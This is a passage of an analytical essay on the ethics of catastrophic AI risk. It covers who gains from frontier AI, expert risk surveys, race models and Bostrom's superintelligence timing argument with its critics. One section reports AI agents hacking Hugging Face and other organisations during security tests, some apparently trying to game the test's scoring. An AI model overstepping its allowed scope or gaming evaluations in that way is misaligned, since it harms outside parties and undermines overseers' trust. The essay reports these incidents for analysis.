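A concern for equality can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that Ann and Ben each have an even chance of ending up with 16 units of well-being or 4. They may share the same fate, so that both get 16 or both get 4, or have opposite fates, so that one gets 16 and the other gets 4. Each person's prospects are the same either way, with an average of 10. With Bovens's square-root formula, someone who dislikes unequal outcomes values the shared fate at 10 and the opposite fates at 9. Someone who dislikes a bad result for the whole group reverses these values. A disaster that kills everyone leaves no inequality between victims and survivors, so people who want stricter limits on that risk need a reason other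 than a concern for spreading harm evenly.

The average test also loses some of its support here. Hansson points out that an effect as extreme as a nuclear war can't be evened out over many decisions, even if every decision in the world maximised expected well-being. Residents who lose from the machine can't count on gaining from a later project, because there would be no later projects after the accident. Harsanyi's argument is unaffected, since it never relied on repetition. Anyone who applies the average test to a danger of this kind therefore has to defend Harsanyi's conditions of rationality directly, including the one that rules out any concern for how Ann's and Ben's prospects compare.

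## Who gains from frontier AI, and who is exposed to its catastrophic risks?

Frontier AI is like the town's dangerous machine if its developers and users get most of the gains while everyone shares the danger. So far, users seem to gain far more than developers. But most people in the world are not users, and anyone who bears the risk and gets nothing still has a complaint, however much users gain.

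### What developers earn

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. This unaudited figure comes from an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported about $17 billion for the same quarter, but that figure may also change because quarterly figures are usually unaudited. The two totals are also counted differently, since Anthropic includes all sales through cloud partners and OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

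Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to twelve months) differ. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. But OpenAI told investors that month that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure for the end of November. The lower figure fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

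Revenue overstates what developers gain, because training and running AI systems is expensive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports quarterly operating losses of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar it took in. The companies' owners gain mainly through the price of their shares. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion on the stock market. These valuations reflect expected future profits, but owners can sell shares for cash now if they find buyers.

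### What users gain

About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and PYMNTS reports that they are 8.5 percent of its weekly users. That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven worldwide. In the United States, 56 percent of adults used some generative AI tool in late 2025, up from 45 percent in August 2024, and 38 percent of workers used one, according to surveys cited in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). The gap suggests that Americans are much more likely than most people to use AI, although the global figure counts only weekly ChatGPT users and the US figures count users of any generative AI tool.

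Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment. They offered each person one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share of people who accepted each amount, they calculated that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* later raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

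Users' valuations varied widely around the average. Half of the users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less, while 12 percent refused even $500. Regular users valued the tools far more than infrequent users did, and people who used them at work valued them more than people who didn't. Income made little difference. The calculation caps the value of a month's access at $500 per person, which makes the total too low. But people may also say they would refuse a hypothetical offer that they would accept if it were real, which would push the total up.

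We can convert these gains into the break-even limits used for the plant's neighbour. The median user gains about $138 a year ($11.48 × 12). With a VSL of $10 million, the person-by-person test lets AI add at most a 1 in 73,000 chance of death a year for this user. For someone with the average gain of $1,494 a year, the limit is 1 in 6,700. Someone who gains nothing, even indirectly, has a limit of zero. (A year without AI may be more than twelve times as bad as a month without it, so the users' limits may be too strict.)

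Collis, one of the researchers, earlier estimated that consumers received 93 percent of the American gains from generative AI in 2024. He compared $97 billion of consumer surplus with about $7 billion of revenue. Developers' share may have been even smaller, since they also have costs. The comparison is now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in about $27 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year, and OpenAI gets most of its revenue from businesses. A fair comparison today would have to include the gains to those businesses and to users in other countries.

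### Do innovators usually keep so little?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), this figure rests on estimates that innovators captured 7 percent of the value in the first year and that their extra profits then shrank by 20 percent a year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on the idea. At that rate, innovators capture less than 1 percent of the value after ten years (0.07 × 0.8¹⁰). Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that most of the benefit went to consumers.

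If AI follows this pattern, the claim that developers take most of the gains is badly wrong. There is some reason to expect it to. NBER notes that information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce, which makes extra profits hard to protect. OpenAI has already cut its prices sharply to compete with Anthropic.

But 2.2 percent is an average over very different industries. NBER contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can keep the gains, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let companies keep a large share of them. Frontier AI could end up closer to pharmaceuticals if few companies can afford to build it, and OpenAI's costs of about $21 billion in one quarter would keep out most competitors.

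Investors seem to expect developers to keep more than Nordhaus's average. The two valuations total $2.65 trillion. If that were all extra profit, and extra profit were 2.2 percent of the social value, society would have to gain about $120 trillion ($2.65 trillion ÷ 0.022), roughly the world's annual output. The calculation is crude because a valuation also includes normal profits. Still, investors must expect enormous benefits to society, an unusually large share for developers, or some of both. They may be mistaken. NBER reports that technology companies gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000, although Nordhaus's estimates would have justified only $400 billion.

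Even if developers keep only 2 percent of the gains, Nordhaus's result doesn't show how the rest is divided among other people. In the town with the machine, the owner took 96 percent of the gains. Suppose he took 2 percent instead and half the residents shared everything else. The other half would still bear the danger and gain nothing, so their complaint would be as strong as before.

### Gains received and gains promised

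Supporters of AI also count gains that nobody has received yet, such as cures for major diseases, longer lives and much faster economic growth. Economists disagree about the growth. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that very large economy-wide gains were hard to foresee given the tasks AI was meant to perform. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the work on consumer surplus, sees potential for massive productivity gains. The evidence on present gains is firmer. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, reports trials and other studies in customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education.

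A promised gain is worth less to a risk bearer than the same gain in hand, because it may never arrive or may not reach her. Suppose that a cure would be worth $50,000 to a woman in a poor country, that AI has a 20 percent chance of producing it in time for her, and that she would then have a 30 percent chance of getting it. Her expected gain is $3,000 (0.2 × 0.3 × $50,000). These numbers are invented. But NBER gives the drug industry as its example of innovators keeping a large share of the value, so even if a cure arrives, high prices could put it beyond her reach for years.

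### Whom each kind of danger reaches

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example to design a disease or shut down a power grid. The victims are the people the attacker targets or the disease reaches, and many may never have used AI. A pandemic could do the most damage in countries with weak hospitals, even if few people there use AI.

In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. At the extreme, this could kill everyone, whether or not they had benefited from AI.

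A local accident, such as a hospital's AI system misreading a scan, mostly harms the people the system is used to serve. If the system is usually better than a tired doctor, the patients exposed to its mistakes also gain from it, as they do with ordinary drug treatment. There may then be no need for a stricter limit to account for a mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk. But some local accidents do involve a mismatch, as when a bank's system wrongly rejects a loan and the applicant bears the harm while the bank keeps the savings from using the system.

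Some dangers fit more than one risk category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats weapons and cyberattacks as one risk, which requires a person to use AI, and dangerous capabilities as another, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or AI with the wrong goals. AI that helps someone build a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

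### What 272 experts said about vulnerability and responsibility

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

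On average, the surveyed experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures, and a 21 percent chance for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to about 12 percent. These estimates are a poor basis for a risk limit because the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is very far from human extinction, and because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030.

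The experts also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and the public both had median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all risks. Developers had ratings of 3 to 4, but mostly because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Companies that provide computing power or data had ratings of 2 for most risks. The order was nearly reversed for responsibility, with governance bodies, such as regulators, and developers of general-purpose AI at 4 to 5 and the public at 2 to 3.

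The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that such a gap is normal. The public is the group most vulnerable to plane crashes, drug side effects and nuclear meltdowns, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. In those fields, compulsory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a reason to act, but the equivalents for AI are new or do not exist.

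The gap between who is vulnerable and who is responsible does not by itself show a mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk. A patient is vulnerable to a drug's side effects and the manufacturer is responsible for them, but the patient also benefits from the drug. Saeri and colleagues did not ask who benefits from AI. The closest they came was to ask about a risk that combined concentrated power with unfairly distributed benefits. The experts gave it an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. One expert wrote that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". This is a prediction, and estimates of consumer surplus so far suggest the opposite.

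The experts rated users about as vulnerable as everyone else, so users don't belong with developers in a single group of winners. A person can gain from AI and still be among those with the most to lose.

### Outsiders harmed during tests

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to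 Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In Hansson's terms, the developers were both decision-makers and beneficiaries, because they decided to run these tests and stood to learn from them. The outside organisations that suffered the attacks were risk bearers with no say. This division was only partial, because Hugging Face's own business depends on AI, and everyone may benefit when a test reveals a dangerous ability before release. The incidents were far too small to indicate how likely a catastrophe is, but they show that outsiders can be harmed before a developer has sold anything.

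### Why a shared danger may not restrain developers

Developers would die in an extinction too, but they have a reason to accept more danger than people who have less to gain from AI. Suppose that an employee's shares in an AI company bring her $100,000 a year. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, she breaks even at a 1 in 100 chance of death a year, while the median user breaks even at 1 in 73,000.

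Competition could weaken the restraint further. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players, such as rival countries, to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. Tan posted the first version in December 2025. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and creates value V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. If it is unsafe, both players lose the same amount D. Their expected payoffs are

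Leader: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Follower: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D.

A player who expects the rival to deploy compares these two payoffs. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p) × D, is in both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S) × p × V > I,

however large D is.

For example, suppose V is $50 billion, I is $10 billion, D is $1,000 billion and p is 90 percent, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The leader's expected loss is $65 billion (45 − 100 − 10 = −65), and the follower's is $100 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would be $35 billion better off leading than following. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the expected losses would be $965 billion and $1,000 billion, and leading would still be better by $35 billion.

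In this example, a player in the race deploys once V passes about $11 billion. A player with no rival would wait until V passed $122 billion, when deploying becomes profitable in expectation. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows because only the upper value rises. A planner who cared about both players would wait until V passed $233 billion, since a catastrophe costs each of them D. Even this planner ignores everyone outside the race. A bystander who gets no share of V faces the same expected loss whichever player wins, and neither player has any reason to consider that loss.

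The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if I don't, with the same chance of disaster. If my waiting led the rival to wait too, I would be choosing between zero and a loss of $65 billion, and a larger D would make me more cautious. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the cost of losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. This explains why the models disagree but doesn't settle which one fits frontier AI. That depends largely on whether rivals can check that the other side is holding back.

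If a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a worse potential catastrophe gives it more reason to race. Suppose it thinks it has a 90 percent chance of deploying safely and the rival has only 85 percent. Following then costs it $150 billion instead of $100 billion, so the advantage of leading grows from $35 billion to $85 billion. Tan interprets public statements by the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as reasoning of this kind. Both players may believe their own system is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

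The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is easier to doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026, so being first has not shut out competitors so far. If the follower in the example received 40 percent of the value, the expected loss would be $83 billion for leading and $82 billion for following, so waiting would be slightly better. Some proposals to share AI's gains rely on this effect. Tan responds that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage that today's products do not, but nobody can test that yet. His model therefore shows that developers could race to disaster despite their own exposure to it, but doesn't prove that they will.

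The table shows each group's gains so far and its exposure. The vulnerability ratings come from Saeri and colleagues and cover all kinds of AI risk together. Human extinction would affect every group equally.

| Group | Gains so far | Vulnerability (1 to 5) | Control over the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and employees of frontier developers | Potentially very large, mostly through shares | 3–4, largely from lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation | High |
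| Providers of computing power and data | Sales to developers | 2 for most risks | Some |
| Heavy users | Often tens of dollars a month, and over $500 for some | 4–5 (all users together) | Little |
| Occasional users | Small for most | 4–5 (all users together) | Little |
| People who do not use AI | None directly, perhaps some through better or cheaper goods | 4–5 | Little, except as voters |
| Organisations that agents attacked during tests | None from the attack, though some benefit from AI in other ways | No separate rating | None over the test |
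| Future generations | None yet, only promised gains | No rating | None |

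## Is advanced AI more like surgery that everyone needs?

Someone who gets nothing from today's AI may still have a lot to gain from more advanced AI, because it might postpone her death by centuries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote much of the early literature on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he now argues that the possibility of much longer lives may make even a high risk of disaster worth taking to get it.

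Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery, while other writers compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but without an operation he will probably die within months. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. In this analogy, everyone has a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that humans could control might cure ageing and most diseases.

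If advanced AI is like surgery that everyone needs, the same people bear the risk and benefit, because everyone who might die in the attempt to build it would also stand to gain from it. Medicine would then be a better reference class for frontier AI than chemical plants, and patients sometimes accept very large risks.

### How the threshold works

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average person alive today would live another 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, so people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1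 ÷ 0.0007).

Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97 percent.

If a more modest success gives people 60 years of life instead of 40, the threshold is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent. If life also improves so that each year after the launch is worth two of today's, the threshold rises to 67 percent.

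The person-by-person test gave a limit of 1 in 73,000 a year for the median user of today's AI tools. Bostrom's limit is so much higher mainly because the benefit he considers is centuries of life rather than a small amount of money.

Bostrom has since said that the simple model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a risk of up to 97 percent is acceptable. His paper also states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

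One reason for caution is that people may value the thousandth year of life less than the next one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them. He therefore tries a formula, using a typical value from health economics, that makes twice as many remaining years only 1.67 times as valuable. In the simple model, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of death for doubling those years from 50 to 40 percent, so people would turn down the coin flip. For 1,400 years, however, the acceptable risk falls only from 97 to 93 percent.

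Impatience makes a bigger difference. Suppose each year of life counts 3 percent less than the one before, which is Bostrom's middle assumption. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 years at full value, and 1,400 years only about 33. The threshold falls to 1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6 = 44 percent.

### Waiting for a safer operation

A heart patient can also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom adds this option by letting the risk of the launch fall each year as safety research advances. Waiting has a cost, because some people die of ordinary causes before the launch. Write m₀ for today's yearly death rate (1 in 40), m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and r for the rate at which the danger falls. In his model, the best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk is

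(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining danger each year, r is about 0.105 and the result is 19 percent. If launching today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the launch should wait 9.4 years, until the risk has fallen to 19 percent. If research removes half the remaining danger each year, the launch should wait until the risk is 3 percent. If it removes only 1 percent a year, people should launch at 69 percent, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly.

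The risk limit depends heavily on how fast safety improves, which nobody knows. Bostrom's 97 percent limit comes from the version of his model in which waiting is not an option.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and slows again after they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to military programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

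Critics also object to the assumption that superintelligence is the only treatment. Ordinary medical research or more limited AI might lengthen lives too, and some people hope to be frozen when they die and revived by later generations, a practice called cryonics. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but he pointed out that progress has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

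If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the now-or-never threshold would fall only slightly, from 97 to 94 percent. If waiting were possible and the danger fell by 10 percent a year, the limit would drop from 19 to 10 percent. Bostrom models the effect of such a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how likely it is, so we can't tell from his results how far to lower the limit to account for that possibility.

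### The old, the sick and the poor

People would want different launch dates even if everyone received the same treatment. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally prefer an early launch because they may not live to see a late one. People whose lives are hard should too, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

Under his formula, two people could benefit from a launch at very different levels of risk. Take a woman of 80 with 8 years left and a man of 20 with 60 years left. If success gives each of them 20 more years, she gains from a launch at any risk below 71 percent (1 − 8 ÷ 28), while he gains only below 25 percent (1 − 60 ÷ 80). If success gives each of them 1,400 years, their ages hardly matter, and the thresholds are 99 and 96 percent.

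Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait for advanced AI. Their populations are younger, but they die earlier and have fewer years left on average. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the gap in remaining years is much smaller. He concludes that the launch should come sooner on the priority view, which gives extra weight to the worse off.

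This conclusion would weaken if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, because the young would then have the most to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom rejects this premise, suggesting that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

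A poor woman has more to gain from an early launch, but only if the treatment reaches her. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country and participants in a successful launch might gain more than others. He leaves how the gains are distributed outside the scope of his paper, although the surgery analogy depends on it.

### Who receives the longer life

Bostrom's model can be extended to cover unequal access, though this step is not in his paper. Let a be the chance that a particular person receives the longer life if the launch succeeds. Otherwise she lives 40 more years, as she would have done anyway. Her life expectancy after a successful launch is 1,400a + 40(1 − a), so her threshold is

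1 − 40 ÷ (1,400a + 40(1 − a)).

With a 1 in 10 chance of access, she can expect 140 + 36 = 176 years after a success, and her threshold is 1 − 40 ÷ 176 = 77 percent. The table gives the threshold for other chances of access. It also shows the separate effects of discounting later years by 3 percent a year and of being able to wait while the danger falls by 10 percent a year.

| Chance of receiving the longer life | Highest risk, now or never | Highest risk, now or never, with discounting | Highest risk when waiting is possible, no discounting |
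|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 97% | 44% | 19% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 7% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The now-or-never figures without discounting are surprisingly high because even a 1 in 100 chance of living another 1,400 years is worth almost 14 extra years in expectation, enough to outweigh a considerable risk of dying. Defenders of rapid development could therefore admit that access would be very unequal and still claim that almost everyone has something to gain.

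That defence depends on giving full weight to years many centuries away. With discounting, the same 1 in 100 chance is worth less than two months, and the acceptable risk falls below 1 percent. Unequal access matters much more to someone who cares mainly about the coming decades.

Late access is much better than none. Suppose the treatment reaches a woman 30 years after the launch. At today's average death rate, she has a 47 percent chance of living to see it. Her now-or-never threshold falls only from 97 to 94 percent without discounting, but from 44 to 13 percent with it. Medicines often get cheaper when their patents expire, so a long delay may be more likely than permanent exclusion. But a government or company that controlled a superintelligence might have reasons to keep the treatment scarce that drug companies do not.

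It also matters whether people know in advance who will be left out. If one person in ten will receive the longer life and everyone has the same chance, each person's threshold is 77 percent. If everyone knows that the treatment will go to the citizens of a few rich countries, those citizens' threshold is 97 percent and everyone else's is zero. Average life expectancy after a success is 176 years either way, so the average test allows a 77 percent risk in both cases, while the person-by-person test allows no risk in the second.

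A successful launch could leave excluded people worse off, for example by taking away their work or political influence. If it made each of their remaining years 10 percent less valuable, they would lose even if the launch carried no risk of death. The surgery analogy leaves this out because curing one patient doesn't usually harm another.

### Risk that builds up over time

Surgery is usually a single event, but developers release one AI system after another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of human extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35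 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent.

The economist Charles Jones studied this kind of cumulative danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The model assumes that people share in the growth. The best stopping time depends greatly on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

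A simplified version shows why. Suppose the AI raises everyone's spending by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they spend in it. Running the AI for another year raises spending by 10 percent in every later year, at a 1 percent risk of losing all those years. That is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what people spend in it. The value of a year of life rises relative to spending as people get richer, because extra money adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

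If each doubling of income adds as much to well-being as the last, the multiple reaches ten after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. For the same AI, if each doubling adds only half as much as the last, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

Bostrom reports that the acceptable total risk in Jones's model becomes much higher if the AI also reduces ordinary deaths. People with plenty of money may get little from more of it, but they still want to live longer. Bostrom's own thresholds are high for the same reason, since he weighs years of life lost against years of life gained.

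The simplified version also shows the effect of sharing the gains. At the start, a 1 percent risk is as bad for each person as losing 6 percent of a year's spending for every year of life she might lose. Someone whose spending rises by only 3 percent a year because of the AI would want it switched off immediately, but a planner who adds up everyone's well-being could keep it running for decades if other people gained enough.

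Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also judge advanced AI by its value to one representative individual. In some of their cases, that individual would prefer not to develop it at all, so assuming that everyone shares the gains does not guarantee a loose risk limit. But a model with one representative individual can't represent a mismatch between the people who gain and the people who bear the risk.

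### Consent and what people want

A heart patient can refuse the operation, but AI developers have not asked the rest of humanity whether to take the risk. Häggström makes a similar point with a taxi driver who, unlike the developers, asks his passengers whether to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström nevertheless doubts that medical consent can be extended to projects that affect whole societies, because giving everyone a veto would block nearly all of them. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

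The analogy has a related problem even if everyone would benefit. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably let him live much longer.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic objected that Bostrom's analysis gave the patient no say. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but an analysis of the options can help him make it. Similarly, he said, one can study what a launch would do for people without settling who should decide on it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means the calculation can't justify launching without asking people first.

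A majority vote would not remove the mismatch either. If 60 percent of people expected to receive the longer life, they could outvote the other 40 percent, who would still bear the danger. But voters who postponed the launch would also be imposing their choice on others. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. Superintelligence would not have saved all of them, since it might fail or its treatments might arrive too late, but a patient with months to live could reasonably complain that healthy voters had decided for him.

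Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of everyone dying in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. This is his guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's coin flip gives it some support.

Some of the difference may come from beliefs about the facts. Someone who doubts that AI could let her live for centuries has little reason to risk her life for it. Bostrom accepts that stated preferences can differ from a person's narrow interests, because people hold different beliefs and care about their families and future generations. But he thinks concern for relatives roughly balances out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers.

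One could reply to Häggström that people are confused and would accept more risk if they thought it through. Häggström calls this paternalism. The objection is especially strong here because the people overruling the public could be developers with far more to gain. He worries that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, will read Bostrom's paper as encouragement to move faster. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, had summarised Bostrom's argument by 16 February in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

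### People who do not exist yet

The surgery analogy also leaves out future generations, who would never be born if an AI launch killed everyone. When a patient dies in surgery, other people are still alive to have children.

Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves those of future generations for later work. The omission is striking because he had earlier argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late to influence anyone.

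In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers that he thinks counting only existing people may be one part of a reasonable ethical view, and so worth studying separately, but he does not endorse it as the whole of ethics. He adds that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. One critic replies that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends.

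Footnotes to the paper make the omission easier to see. Bostrom says his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. A launch certain to kill a random 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then be as good for existing people as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, yet it is better for humanity's future because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress, and that it would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both points may explain why the first launch seems worse, but they don't show that the second is acceptable.

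Even limited concern for future people would change the risk limit considerably. In the earlier example, a launch today carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining danger each year. If only existing people count, the best wait is 9.4 years, which gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years and leaves a 19 percent risk. Waiting 20 years instead would reduce their life expectancy by roughly a tenth, to about 813 years, and the risk of extinction by about two-thirds, to 6 percent.

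Häggström had preferred not to rest his case on future generations. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. Counting 10¹⁶ possible future people as well, an estimate he takes from Bostrom's earlier work, raises the figure to 10 billion. He thinks such numbers distract from a danger to everyone alive now. But in Bostrom's model, concern for people alive now can also be a reason to accept a large risk, if they stand to gain enough. An argument for a strict limit that leaves out future generations therefore needs another reason to reject that risk, such as the lack of consent or the likelihood that many people will never receive the treatment.

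## Who sets the limit for frontier AI now, and do they consider who benefits?

Frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk their systems may impose on other people, which is unusual. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation. In those industries, government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable after weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm, and companies must prove that their products are safe enough.

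Governments have begun to require AI developers to have safety frameworks, but leave much of the content to the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a Californian law that allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework, so each developer is held to limits it chose itself.

In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires a safety margin and criteria for accepting risk, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The margin has to allow for tests that miss something, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people bypass. Each of these could make a risk estimate wrong, regardless of who benefits. Levy and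 Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither the AI Act nor any other major regulatory framework states the acceptable risk as a number.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Company frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, such a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold shows what Astra can do with the right tools and access, but not how likely a disaster is or what likelihood OpenAI would accept.

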